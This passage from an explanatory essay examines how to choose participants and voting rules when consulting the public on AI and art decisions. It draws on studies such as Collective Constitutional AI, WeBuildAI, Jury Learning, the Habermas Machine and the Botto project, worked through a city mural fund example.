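| Appointed committee | The rules and its own past decisions | A mandate from whoever appointed it | Regular meetings | People without connections or free time |
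| Random sample of the public | How opinion divides | A claim to reflect the public | Recruiting and briefing strangers | Very small groups, and people who decline |
| People affected | What living with the result is like | Consent, or at least a fair hearing | Finding and reaching them | People affected only slightly, such as taxpayers |

### Artists and cultural experts

Practitioners can notice things that others would miss. For *Dialogue with the Machine and Dialogue with the Art World* (2024), Qadri, Mirowski and colleagues brought together three artists and three commentators (an art historian, an architectural historian and a museum curator) to judge how well image generators serve art about the Persian Gulf region. After a first workshop, the artists experimented with the tools for several weeks, and the group then discussed the results in a second workshop.

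The first workshop changed one artist's project. The curator had described how Western collections define Persian culture through certain historical objects, while the art historian had described that culture through everyday acts of resistance. The artist combined the two by generating images of carpets and ceramics with protest slogans such as "Woman, Life, Freedom". The lettering looked woven into the carpet, but it was gibberish. The curator compared it to the squiggles that nineteenth-century orientalist painters used for carpet patterns. A judge who didn't know those paintings would probably have seen only an attractive carpet with garbled text.

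The experts disagreed about how open cultural archives should be. One artist's discussions with the curator led to the idea of an open library of cultural images that anyone could edit, like Wikipedia. Another artist and the art historian preferred archives with restricted access. "Maybe it's OK for Iran to have these secrets," the art historian said. If the organisers had listened to only one pair, they would have received a clear recommendation without learning that other experts would oppose it.

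Qadri and colleagues recruited all six people through their own professional networks. The artists had exhibited at places such as the Venice Biennale and the Centre Pompidou, and the commentators worked at American universities and British museums. *Appointment*, in which organisers choose the members themselves, tends to produce panels like this one, with qualified people who are easy to reach and whose colleagues already respect them. The study also had no comparison group of artists who worked without commentators, so it is better evidence of what such a panel can notice than of how much the panel improves the art.

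The format is also slow. The arts fund could hold several weeks of discussion about one important commission or to write its selection rules, but not about each of its 1,000 proposals.

### Appointed committees

A standing committee is more practical for frequent decisions. Its members know the rules and remember earlier cases, so they can treat similar proposals alike. If the city council appoints them, residents also know whom to hold responsible. But a council tends to appoint people it has heard of, and daytime meetings exclude people who cannot leave work.

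Hospital ethics committees are a long-established example. They typically include doctors, nurses and people trained in ethics, law or pastoral care. They usually advise on difficult cases, while the doctors and the patient, or the patient's representative, decide. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* reports a survey of 400 German anaesthetists and internists, of whom 81.8 per cent said their clinics offered ethics counselling. Among the doctors without access, 91.8 per cent saw a need for it. Only 59.3 per cent of those with access had ever used it. Some of the others may never have needed it, but a hospital cannot assume that doctors will consult its ethics committee.

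The survey also asked about software that would predict what an incapacitated patient would want. 122 doctors mentioned faster or easier decisions, the most common benefit named. Only three doctors thought the software would introduce no risks.

Such software is meant to fill a gap in the committee. The patient has the strongest claim to be heard but cannot speak, and the committee's members may never have met the patient before the illness. An accurate prediction would inform the committee, but it would not be the patient's consent, and a doctor in a hurry might treat it as if it were. The patient's relatives also need a chance to dispute the prediction, because they may know of a conversation that the software has no record of.

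### Random samples of the public

A *lottery* gives everyone on a list the same chance of an invitation, including people the organisers have never heard of. But some groups may decline more often than others. Suppose half of a city's residents rent their homes and half own, and 5 per cent of renters and 15 per cent of owners accept an invitation to join a panel. Three-quarters of the panel will then be owners. The organisers can correct this by reserving half the seats for renters, but only if they know who rents. Even then, the renters who accept may differ from those who decline.

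Small panels also miss small groups. If people in the hostel make up 1 per cent of the district, a random panel of 12 has an 89 per cent chance of including none of them. A panel of 100 would still miss them 37 per cent of the time.

In an experiment called *Collective Constitutional AI*, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried to give the public a say in a language model's rules. Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a written list of principles such as choosing the least harmful response. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), the organisers invited about 1,000 Americans to "help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!"

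For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a survey company recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the American population in age, gender, income and region, but its tools did not allow matching by race. The organisers also screened out people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family and friends, because an earlier trial without this filter had produced poor data. The filter may have excluded many people, since only 58 per cent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT in March 2023. These people had as much standing as anyone else but lacked the knowledge the organisers required. Huang and colleagues recommend more teaching for communities that have had little contact with AI.

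Participants used Polis, an online platform, to vote on one another's proposed rules, and could add their own after voting on 30. They submitted 1,127 statements, which moderators cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that this kind of training could not fulfil, such as having the AI report crimes.

Software then sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted. Each rule's score was the share of one group that agreed with it, multiplied by the share of the other group that agreed. The organisers kept the rules that scored above about 0.72, a cut-off that gave the public's constitution the same number of ideas as Anthropic's own. For example, a rule with the support of 90 per cent of the larger group and 60 per cent of the smaller one would score 0.54 and fail, even though almost four in five participants agreed with it. (The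 published groups contain 1,094 people, 92 more than the sample, so their exact sizes are uncertain.)

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring protects the smaller of the two groups, but not people who are a minority within both. If 5 per cent of each group hated a rule and everyone else agreed with it, the rule would score 0.90 and pass easily. Adding more people from the hostel to the panel would not help them much under this method unless their votes on other rules also set them apart.

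About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public emphasized objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more, and more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in which constitution they used. The models scored about equally on language and mathematics tests, and people who chatted with both found little difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. The model with the public's rules showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability. It was also more willing to answer some controversial factual questions, such as whether the moon landing was fake.

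The public's rules therefore changed the model's behaviour, though the experiment did not measure how closely the model followed each rule. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated this for models trained on constitutions.

### Who acts on the answer

A random sample can reflect the public and still have no power. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 English readers in 19 countries ranked possible responses to sensitive questions. OpenAI compared their rankings with its own rules for its models and turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes. It then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest. The participants never saw the final proposals.

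For the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic instead consulted more than a dozen outside reviewers, including two who teach at Harvard Law School, as well as a California judge and a Vatican official (Harvard Gazette, *One effort to safeguard humanity*, 2026). Such people can probably spot contradictions that a random sample would miss, but they have no mandate from the model's users. Jonathan Zittrain, one of the reviewers, noted that Anthropic does not claim the document is a constitution in the sense of "flowing from the governed".

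Two recent proposals would give ordinary people more power over AI. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) suggests a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would serve for two years and choose three constitutions for AI models. Companies would have to adopt one of the three to win federal contracts. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) calls for a citizens' assembly independent of AI companies and national governments.

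Members of Frazier's council would first receive a three-month briefing. This would give them some expertise but make them less typical of the public, and many people could not spare the time. AI experts in government and industry would write the training materials, so they could influence the council without sitting on it. A city fund that briefs residents about murals has the same problem if the AI adviser writes the briefing.

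### Stake and self-selection

The fund could choose people by *stake* instead of at random, inviting those with the most to gain or lose. This is the surest way to reach the hostel, but the fund has to draw a boundary. Inviting everyone who lives within 100 metres would include a neighbour who always keeps the blinds closed and exclude a woman who waits for her bus beside the wall every day. A large stake can also be a conflict of interest. The owner of the wall may care more about the rent than the picture, which is a reason to hear the owner's view but not to let the owner decide alone.

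An open invitation avoids drawing a boundary, but it relies on *self-selection*. Suppose that 550 neighbours mildly favour the mayor's portrait and 450 strongly oppose it. If 2 per cent of the supporters and 10 per cent of the opponents write to the fund, it will receive 11 letters in favour and 45 against. About 80 per cent of the letters will be against the portrait, even though 55 per cent of the neighbours favour it. The letters show that the opponents care more, which a simple survey might miss, but the fund can't use them to estimate how many opponents there are.

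Self-selection also favours people with time. *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (Perry, Boudiaf and colleagues, 2026) argues that the unpaid work of running a shared creative archive falls to whoever can afford to do it. The people the archive is meant to support are often the least able to help run it. The fund should therefore pay residents for their time, as it pays its panel members.

Asking the right people is of limited use if they can answer only part of the question. Perry and colleagues describe a trust in which 15 British choirs agreed to let developers train AI models on recordings of their singing. The choirs have no say in who may adapt the resulting models or what happens to them after the exhibition they recorded for. By contrast, members of the TRANSFER Data Trust, an artists' cooperative, vote every three months on who looks after their shared archive, but even they cannot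 withdraw their work from a model already trained on it.

### Who may vote in an AI duidu

Some online communities have written their own rules about who is qualified to judge. Shen, Carrera and colleagues (2026), in *But Can You Draw It Live?*, interviewed 17 members of a Chinese community whose customers commission anime-style drawings. When someone suspects an artist of secretly using AI, the two can agree to an "AI duidu", a bet in which the artist draws a new picture on a livestream. Community members then vote on whether the artist used AI for the disputed picture, though no AI system consults them.

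Voters usually have to be recognised artists or experienced customers. Artists may have to be certified by a commission platform, charge a minimum price or have a certain number of followers, while customers may have to show payment records. Some votes give artists' answers more weight, and one prominent artist's opinion has sometimes settled a dispute that the vote could not.

These rules are meant to select for expertise. An experienced artist can notice that the accused artist draws hands completely differently on the livestream. But interviewees admitted that some customers who had spent a lot could not recognise AI images, and that certified artists were not necessarily good at it either. The community also cannot easily check its verdicts, because a skilled artist who used AI to save time may be able to draw an equally good picture by hand. Accusers won most of the bets. One interviewee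 said this was because people rarely challenge artists whose work shows no obvious problems. Voters who strongly oppose AI might also be too ready to convict, and the interviews cannot show which explanation is right.

Members disagree about whether tracing an AI image or using one for inspiration counts as "using AI", so the vote can decide what the community allows as well as what the artist did. Spending records and follower counts are a poor way to choose who makes that decision. A first-time customer who paid for the disputed picture has an obvious stake, but might not have spent enough to vote.

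Newcomers also suffer when insiders write the rules. One accused artist thought finishing the drawing by hand would be enough to win, and learned only after losing that it was not. Only three of the 17 interviewees had been accused, so the study may understate such complaints. The arts fund could protect newcomers by publishing its rules on panel membership before it receives any proposals.

### Panels of simulated people

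It would be much cheaper to give a language model 200 short profiles of residents and have it answer as each of them. In theory, this simulated panel could even include people who would never attend a meeting. But a model can predict individuals fairly well and still misrepresent the group. Suppose every resident has a 55 per cent chance of accepting the mayor's portrait, and nothing in the profiles shows who will refuse it. The most accurate prediction for each resident is "accept". The model will be right for about 55 per cent of residents, but the simulated panel will approve the portrait by 200 votes to none.

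The model could instead draw each answer at random, with a 55 per cent chance of "accept". That would restore the split, but only because the model already had that figure, which the fund would need a survey to get. The panel still wouldn't show who objects or why.

The available evidence suggests that models lose variety. In the kidney study by Dickerson and colleagues, the models' answers varied much less than people's. Using several models may not help much, since the six that Lyu and colleagues tested on creativity seemed to make many of the same mistakes. Neither experiment asked models to play particular people. Detailed profiles might produce more variety, but a model that tends to give one answer could also turn the profiles into stereotypes.

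Training on real answers helps, but the trained models in the kidney study were still bad at predicting when people would rather flip a coin. The fund would also have to consult many residents before it could build such a model, and again when their opinions changed.

OpenAI's project suggests where models may be least reliable. A model that ranked responses according to the company's rules agreed with the participants about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in areas such as political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories. Because the model was applying OpenAI's rules rather than imitating the participants, this is only indirect evidence about simulated people. If simulations share this weakness, they will be worst at the contested questions for which the fund most needs a panel. OpenAI also had a model read the participants' comments and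 propose new rules. In one conversation, a researcher inferred that participants would want the AI to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent, but the automated method missed it.

A model trained on the public's own rules is still not a substitute for the public. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on the public's constitution matched Americans' political opinions slightly less well than the model trained on Anthropic's, across the whole political spectrum. They think the public's rules about impartiality made the model refuse more often to give an opinion. The participants may well have wanted a chatbot that avoids giving political opinions, but a model simulating a panel of the public has to give them.

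A simulated panel could be useful for finding confusing questions before real people see them. But a simulated resident has no standing in the decision, because it does not live opposite the wall and cannot consent on behalf of someone who does. A prediction may be the best information available for an unconscious patient, but the people in the hostel can answer for themselves, and the fund would have to talk to them anyway to write realistic profiles for the panel.

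## Putting the question and combining the answers

Once the fund has chosen a panel, it has to decide what to ask the members and what rule will turn their answers into one decision. That rule is called *aggregation*. Either choice can change which mural goes up, even if nobody on the panel changes their mind.

### Ratings, rankings and pairwise comparisons

The fund can ask members to rate every mural from 0 to 10, rank them all from best to worst, or compare them two at a time. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, want a format that people find natural, that reveals what they value and that a system can use. Sorting options alphabetically, for example, would be easy but reveal nothing about people's values.

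*Ratings* show how strongly people feel. A member who gives three murals 9, 8 and 1 has a different view from one who gives them 9, 2 and 1, though both rank them in the same order. However, one member's 7 may be another's 5, and members can exaggerate. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, two people rate an option 6 and a third thinks it deserves 3. If she answers honestly, the average is 5. If she gives it 0, the average falls to 4, which is closer to what she wants. The median (the middle rating) is 6 either way, so she gains nothing by exaggerating. But the median ignores how much a minority objects, so ratings of 8, 8, 8, 0 and 0 have the same median as five ratings of 8.

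Rankings avoid the problem of differing scales, but they hide how far apart members think the options are. Members can still vote tactically, for instance by ranking a strong rival to their favourite last. Conitzer and colleagues note that every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards people for misreporting their preferences.

A *pairwise comparison* is the easiest single question to answer, but ten murals make 45 pairs and 1,000 proposals make 499,500. A system that relies on comparisons therefore has to collect some and predict the rest. The form should let people say they cannot choose, since many participants in the kidney study would rather have flipped a coin.

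Conitzer and colleagues suggest letting people choose the format of their answers, including free text that a language model would convert into ratings or a ranking. This would help people who dislike scoring art, but they should be able to check the result because the model could convert their votes incorrectly.

### Answering before or after discussion

If the panel talks first, members may follow whoever speaks first or most confidently. If they only answer privately, a member who knows that the mayor's demolitions cost some neighbours their homes has no chance to tell the others. The fund can avoid both problems by collecting private answers, holding a discussion and then collecting private answers again. It should also withhold the adviser's recommendation until the first answers are in.

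*Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a method for citizens to divide a public budget. The method follows a similar order, in which participants review all 30 project proposals on their own before they meet for a workshop.

The fund should keep both sets of answers. If support for the portrait rises from four members to seven during the discussion, the three who switched may have learned something or given in. Asking them privately why they switched would help show which.

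### One winner or several

A panel choosing a mural for a single wall has to pick one winner, but many other consultations do not need to. Conitzer and colleagues discuss rules that select several options. They compare a divided public to friends who cannot agree on a restaurant and might do better to split up.

Suppose the fund has ten walls, and 60 per cent of residents want herons while 40 per cent want scenes from the old shipyard. A separate majority vote on each wall would put herons on all ten, while a proportional rule would put herons on six and the shipyard on four. The Method of Equal Shares, which *Komitee Equal Shares* extends, works towards a proportional result by giving each voter an equal part of the budget. A project gets money only if its supporters can pay for it out of their parts.

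If the panel only advises the council, it can report that five members favour the portrait and four oppose it, give their reasons, and leave the decision to the councillors.

### Three murals and three winners

When the panel does need a single winner, the voting rule can determine which mural wins. Suppose nine members rank three murals as follows.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
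| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | C | B | A |
| 2 | B | C | A |

*Plurality* counts only first choices, so A wins with four votes even though the other five members rank it last. The rule favours the option with the largest group of enthusiasts, regardless of how everyone else ranks it.

A *runoff* removes the mural with the fewest first choices, which is B, and transfers its votes. Both of B's supporters prefer C to A, so C wins by five votes to four. To win a runoff, a mural needs enough first choices to avoid elimination and a majority against its last rival. A mural that many people like but few like best can be eliminated early.

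The *Borda count* gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. B wins with 11 points, against 8 each for A and C. Only two members rank B first, but nobody ranks it last, and the rule rewards this broad acceptability.

B would also win a direct vote against either rival, by 5 to 4 against A and 6 to 3 against C, which is a good argument for choosing it. The Borda count does not always pick the mural that would win every direct vote, though. The count also treats a second place as worth exactly half a first, even if A's four supporters dislike B almost as much as C. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports the classic criticism that the rule can favour bland options over distinctive ones that people love or hate. The rule would suit a festival commission that is supposed to be daring less well than the wall opposite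 the hostel, whose residents cannot avoid the picture.

A developer can end up using the Borda count without choosing it. One common way to train a language model is to collect pairwise comparisons and give every option a single score, so that the gap between two scores predicts how often people prefer one option to the other. Halpern and colleagues show that with unlimited data and no restrictions on the scores, the usual version of this method ranks options in the same order as the Borda count. If we pick a member of the panel and a rival to B at random, the member prefers B in 11 of the 18 possible combinations. The figure is 8 for both A and C, so the method would give them equal scores and predict an even split between them, although five of the nine members prefer C to A.

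Near-duplicates can also change the result of a Borda count. Suppose the artist of mural A submits a second version with a different border, and everyone ranks it just below the original. With four murals, a first place is worth three points. A now wins with 17 points, ahead of B with 16, although nobody's opinion of A, B or C has changed. Under plurality, a copy can instead make A lose. If A's four supporters split evenly between the two versions, C wins with three votes. An adviser that drafts the options could therefore change the result by offering several versions of the same idea. The fund can prevent this by merging near-duplicates before the vote or by using a voting rule that near-duplicates do not affect.

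### WeBuildAI

The fund cannot hold a vote on every proposal it receives. One solution is for people to judge a sample of cases and let software apply their views to the rest. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tried this in *WeBuildAI* with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit whose volunteers deliver surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. Employees chose by hand which organisation got each donation, often picking whatever was convenient, and 20 per cent of the organisations got 70 per cent of the donations. Sending more food to poorer areas would be fairer but could mean longer drives, so somebody had to decide how much further volunteers should drive to reach people in greater need.

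Over the course of a year, the researchers worked with 23 participants, drawn from the nonprofit's staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors. Fifteen completed all the individual sessions. The process had five steps:

1. The researchers chose the factors that mattered, such as travel time, poverty rates and the time since an organisation's last donation, based on earlier interviews with people involved in the service.
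2. Each participant compared pairs of possible recipients, and software learned from the answers how much weight that person gave to each factor.
3. Participants who wanted more control could write a rule of their own by giving points to each factor. They then looked at sample decisions from both models and picked the one that represented them better.
4. For each donation, every participant's model ranked all the possible recipients, and the Borda count combined the rankings.
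5. The employee who made the match saw the top recommendations, with the average rank that each group's models had given them.

The last step is useful because it shows disagreement between groups. An employee can see, for example, that the volunteers' models ranked a recipient much lower than the other groups' models did.

When the researchers tested the algorithm on past donations, it distributed food more equitably than the employees had, without reducing efficiency, which they measured by the distance the food travelled. Participants were confident that their models represented their beliefs. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), which shares some authors with the food project, reports that many participants answered as many as 100 comparisons and that the resulting models predicted about 90 per cent of their choices. Lee and colleagues chose the Borda count partly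 because it copes well with prediction errors.

Even if the models represent the participants well, the participants may not represent everyone affected. They were volunteers, all but one were white, and the people who eat the donated food did not take part. Lee and colleagues also found that the way people build a model may influence the beliefs it captures. Someone who writes "poverty matters most" as a rule might still favour short drives when comparing real choices, and it is unclear whether a model based on the rule or one based on the choices should vote on their behalf.

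Later papers seem to have borrowed the design more than tested it. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) used the models of 18 stakeholders in simulations. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggested a similar vote among AI models contributed by different people but did not implement it.

### Jury learning

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) also predicts how individuals would vote, but it lets the system's developer choose whose votes to predict. The system learns a model of each labeller from examples that people from different groups have already labelled. The developer sets up a jury by reserving seats for people with particular characteristics. The system then fills the seats at random with labellers who fit and predicts each juror's decision on a new case. It repeats this draw many times. The verdict is the median of the juries' average votes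 (a "median of means"), so one unusual draw has little effect. The developer also sees charts of the possible outcomes.

The makeup of a jury can decide the outcome. Suppose 12 jurors rate the mayor's portrait from 1 to 7, and the fund accepts any average above 4.5. Residents whose families lost their homes would give it 2, and everyone else would give it 6. If two jurors come from those families, the average is 5.3 and the fund accepts the portrait, but if six do, the average falls to 4 and the fund refuses it.

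Reserved seats give more influence to a small group that bears most of the harm but would lose almost any ordinary vote. The charts can also show the developer that a different jury would have disagreed. However, a developer who tries several juries before choosing one can get almost any verdict on a contested case. The fund could prevent this by publishing the allocation of seats, and the reasons for it, before it runs the system.

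The jurors are also predictions based on past answers. If the portrait raises an issue that none of the earlier examples raised, the system has little basis for predicting their judgement. The predictions also cannot change in response to the other jurors' arguments, as a real juror's opinion might. WeBuildAI has the same limitation once its models start voting.

### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, kept people involved throughout. Their system, the Habermas Machine, is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. It writes a statement that a small group, usually of five people, might endorse. A discussion of one question takes about 15 minutes:

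1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each person would rank them, and a voting rule that near-duplicates cannot distort selects the best ones.
3. The participants rank these statements, and the same rule picks a winner.
4. Each person privately criticises the winning statement.
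5. The system writes revised statements, the participants rank them, and each person finally chooses between the best original and the best revision.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one, 75 groups compared the system's statements with statements by a group member who had received some training as a mediator and could earn a bonus. Participants preferred the system's statement 56 per cent of the time. Its statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. The human mediators were not professionals, so this does not show that the system would do better than a professional mediator.

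The paper's summary says that outside judges also rated the system's statements higher for perceived fairness. In the detailed results, however, the judges found the statements clearer and more informative, with no significant difference in whether they summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

Criticism made the statements better. In three further sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement 64 to 68 per cent of the time. To test whether they just liked whatever they saw last, the researchers also had the system write some revisions without using the criticisms. Participants ranked those lower.

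The revisions also gave the minority view more weight. On average, 29 per cent of a divided group held that view. By the researchers' measure of the text, it had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. People's opinions still moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

Groups also became less divided. In the first set, the share of groups whose members were all on the same side of an issue rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. In a comparison experiment, participants read and rated one another's opinions, and agreement did not change. Tessler and colleagues call this an unmediated exchange of views, but the participants could not reply to one another, so an ordinary conversation might still have worked. The researchers also found signs of similar convergence when a group preferred the human mediator's statement, so the procedure may matter more than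 whether the mediator is a machine.

The same team repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to match the UK population, who met online for three weekly sessions, and again found more agreement afterwards. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, while views on Brexit did not change. The sessions included no expert testimony, and the system does not check facts, so a group can agree on something false.

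The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* notes that relatively little empirical work has examined how well language models support deliberation. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the study's statistics but argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of democratic participation. Tessler and colleagues partly agree, conceding that people who only write to a machine do not get to know one another.

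The arts fund has a more practical problem, which is that a group can endorse a statement without agreeing on what to do. All nine members might approve "The mural should honour the neighbourhood's history and acknowledge the families who lost their homes", and then split five to four over the portrait, so the fund would still need a vote. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly.

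### Whether a vote can replace moral theory

Conitzer and colleagues argue that companies already combine conflicting judgements when they train language models on human feedback, usually without examining their rule for doing so. The researchers want developers to draw on social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, because they expect it to make systems fairer, more accurate on factual questions and more widely accepted.

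Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s that, with three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can meet four modest conditions at once. The rule should work whatever rankings people submit, follow any unanimous preference, avoid giving one person all the power, and rank two options only by how people rank those two. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that we have to give up the last condition. Removing a losing option can then change the winner, as happens with the three murals. Under plurality, removing C changes the winner from A to B, and in the runoff, removing A changes it from C to B.

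Baum and Slavkovik argue that developers cannot avoid moral theory by holding a vote. Developers still have to choose who votes, how to measure people's views and which voting rule to use, and Baum and Slavkovik consider all of these moral choices. They argue that voting only moves the moral reasoning into these choices, where it is harder to see.

They also point out that each voter has already combined several considerations before voting. Their example is a moderator who must decide whether to remove the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child during a war. Removing it protects the child's dignity, while keeping it preserves a historical document and public access to it. A moderator who counts the considerations for each option will keep the photograph, by two to one, but one who rejects any option with a serious objection cannot accept either. A ballot would not show why these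 two moderators disagree about what to do when they agree about every consideration.

Some decisions may not be the majority's to make. Baum and Slavkovik draw on the economist Amartya Sen's idea that certain matters should be left to particular individuals. If someone wants their own phone to block nude images, most users' views on nudity are irrelevant. Similarly, a family might have a claim to refuse a mural of their dead son, however many neighbours like it.

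The Moral Machine survey shows how a popular vote can conflict with a principle. It has collected 40 million decisions, according to its team's article in Behavioral Scientist, *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*. Its users largely approved of saving children at the expense of the elderly, whereas a German expert commission rejected any discrimination by age. The team thinks such results should inform policymakers but not set policy, partly because the participants were self-selected and the scenarios were simplified. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* adds that participants may have been poorly informed or in a hurry.

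The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Conitzer and colleagues treat the choice of participants as an open question, and also ask whether every vote should count equally. Baum and Slavkovik do not reject voting, and they consider protection against near-duplicates and tactical voting fairly uncontroversial. They differ over whether a good procedure can replace agreement on moral principles. The mural example supports Baum and Slavkovik here, because the nine ballots don't determine which rule to use. But social choice theory also shows that the same ballots support three different winners depending on the rule, which helps make the moral choice explicit.

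Robinson distinguishes between treating people's views as evidence and looking for a compromise, and the appropriate rule depends on which the fund is doing. If it wants evidence about which mural is best, it can reasonably give more weight to members with better judgement. If it wants a compromise, equal votes and some protection for people who strongly object make more sense.

Participants can also help choose the rule. In *Komitee Equal Shares*, they vote on how much of the budget should follow individual votes and how much should follow shared goals. That vote needs a rule too, but people may find it easier to agree on a rule before they know which projects it will favour.

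### Recording dissent

A narrow vote can easily look like consensus once it reaches the council as "The panel chose mural B". The fund can avoid this by publishing the following with every decision:

- the number of people who submitted each ranking, and how many abstained or could not choose
- the voting rule, which the fund should fix before anyone votes, and whether another common rule would have produced a different winner
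- members' private answers before and after the discussion, without names
- the strongest reason against the decision, in words that the members who hold it have approved

For the three murals, the record would show that B won the Borda count with 11 points, to 8 each for A and C, though only two of the nine members ranked it first. It would also show that A would have won under plurality voting and C in a runoff. A councillor who reads this will know that B is a compromise and that many people would have preferred another mural.

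The record should also show how many people voted, because a small random panel, like the five residents judging the portrait, can easily vote against the public's preference.

The fund should publish the full set of ratings as well as the average, and when a group endorses a statement, the fund should report separately how the members would vote on the actual decision. Otherwise, a joint statement can hide disagreement. The German commission's report, for example, recommended programming cars to reduce the number of injuries, but also prohibited weighing victims against one another. The Moral Machine team suspects that the experts combined two contradictory opinions in one recommendation. It is hard to see how an engineer could follow both, though either could have been acted on alone.

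## What the system shows people and what it learns from their choices

The nine members who ranked murals A, B and C saw only those three, so somebody had already rejected the year's other proposals. If the fund trains its adviser on the nine rankings, the adviser will apply them to murals that no member has seen. Under any voting rule, a consulting system keeps the power to select what people see and to generalise from their answers.

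Botto is an art project designed by the German artist Mario Klingemann. Each week, its software generates images, shows people a small selection to vote on, and learns from their votes. The project then auctions the winning image. Holders of a cryptocurrency called $BOTTO govern the project through an organisation called BottoDAO.

### One week at Botto

According to Botto's own documentation, a normal week goes roughly like this:

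1. A program combines random words and phrases into prompts, and image models turn the prompts into as many as 70,000 images.
2. A "taste model", trained on earlier votes, picks 350 of the images.
3. These join 700 images left over from earlier weeks. Voters see two images at a time and choose one, or skip the pair.
4. The image with the most voting points wins and goes to auction. The 349 images with the fewest points leave the pool.
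5. The project uses the votes on all the images, including the losers, to train the taste model and the program that writes the prompts.

Voters therefore see about one new image in 200. *Botto* (Klingemann, Hudson and Epstein, 2022) describes an earlier version that made 4,000 images a week and also showed voters 350 of them, or about one in 11. The software's output has since grown more than seventeenfold, while the number of new images people judge has stayed the same. *Who Chooses the Artwork?* (Yu and Wohl, 2026) concludes that voters and software share control over Botto's art unequally, because voters can respond only to images the taste model has selected.

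The voting app makes a second selection. Botto's *Voting Points (VP)* explains that each image has a score, which is the share of its viewings that led to a vote. The app shows a high-scoring image 80 per cent of the time and a low-scoring one 20 per cent. New images keep the top score until ten people have seen them, so all of them get a chance. But images leave the pool based on their points rather than their scores, and images shown more often have more chances to collect points.

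### What a vote counts for

Anyone who logs in gets 100 voting points for the week. Each $BOTTO token a holder locks up in the project for the week adds one more, and certain collectible passes add hundreds. Someone with 2,000 tokens locked up can therefore put about as many points behind an image as 20 people with no tokens. Unused points expire at the end of the week.

Training uses a different rule for the same votes, one closer to counting people than counting money. If 500 people each give an image one vote, the image gains more weight in training than if one person gives it 2,000. A rich holder can do a lot to decide this week's winner but has less influence over what the taste model will select next week. The training rule works only if the project can tell when one person has opened several accounts.

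Neither rule reveals why somebody voted. Botto initially used its auction income to buy back tokens, to raise the value of the rest. Klingemann and colleagues acknowledge that this encouraged people to vote for images that would fetch a high price. Fortune's *An ‘inverse cyborg’ named Botto is using AI and blockchain technology* (2025) reports Klingemann's remark that voters may be torn between their own taste and what they think will sell. Botto trains on votes rather than sale prices, but those votes may reflect guesses about prices. The arts fund could have the same problem if panel members choose the mural they expect the council to approve.

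Outsiders can check very little of this. BottoDAO's votes on how to run the project are public, but the weekly art votes take place inside the app, where outsiders can't inspect them. Yu and Wohl relied on the project's documents, and two of the three people who wrote the 2022 description worked on Botto. According to Botto, Klingemann is the only person who works on the AI code, and he adjusts how votes enter the training. The limit on a single voter's influence is sensible in principle, but there is no independent evidence of how well it works.

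### How a shortlist narrows

Botto uses several image models. Each week it adjusts each model's share of the new images in proportion to the votes its images received. If a model's share falls below 5 per cent and voting does not raise it again, Botto stops using the model, although the community can bring it back.

Suppose the arts fund treated subjects in the same way. Half of the designs on the first shortlist show herons and half show the old shipyard, and each heron design gets 20 per cent more votes than each shipyard design. Herons then make up 55 per cent of the second shortlist and 59 per cent of the third. After ten rounds of voting they make up 86 per cent. After 17, the shipyard falls below 5 per cent and disappears, and no later vote can restore it. Residents have had the same mild preference for herons throughout.

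There are signs that something like this happened at Botto. Estorick (2026), an art editor, looked at the first 52 winning works and saw the range of colours narrow over time and human figures become rarer. His essay appeared in a book published by BottoDAO and includes no measurements. It also covers only the winners, so it cannot show whether the shortlist narrowed or the voters' tastes changed. By contrast, the project's own recap of a later period praises the variety of the images.

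Botto's designers anticipated this problem, so the software deliberately adds some images that differ from what voters have seen before, to avoid settling into a niche too quickly. A slower process, introduced in July 2025, makes only a few hundred images a week. Botto's *Creative Reasoning* reserves a sixth of the voting pool for them, so their share doesn't depend on how many there are.

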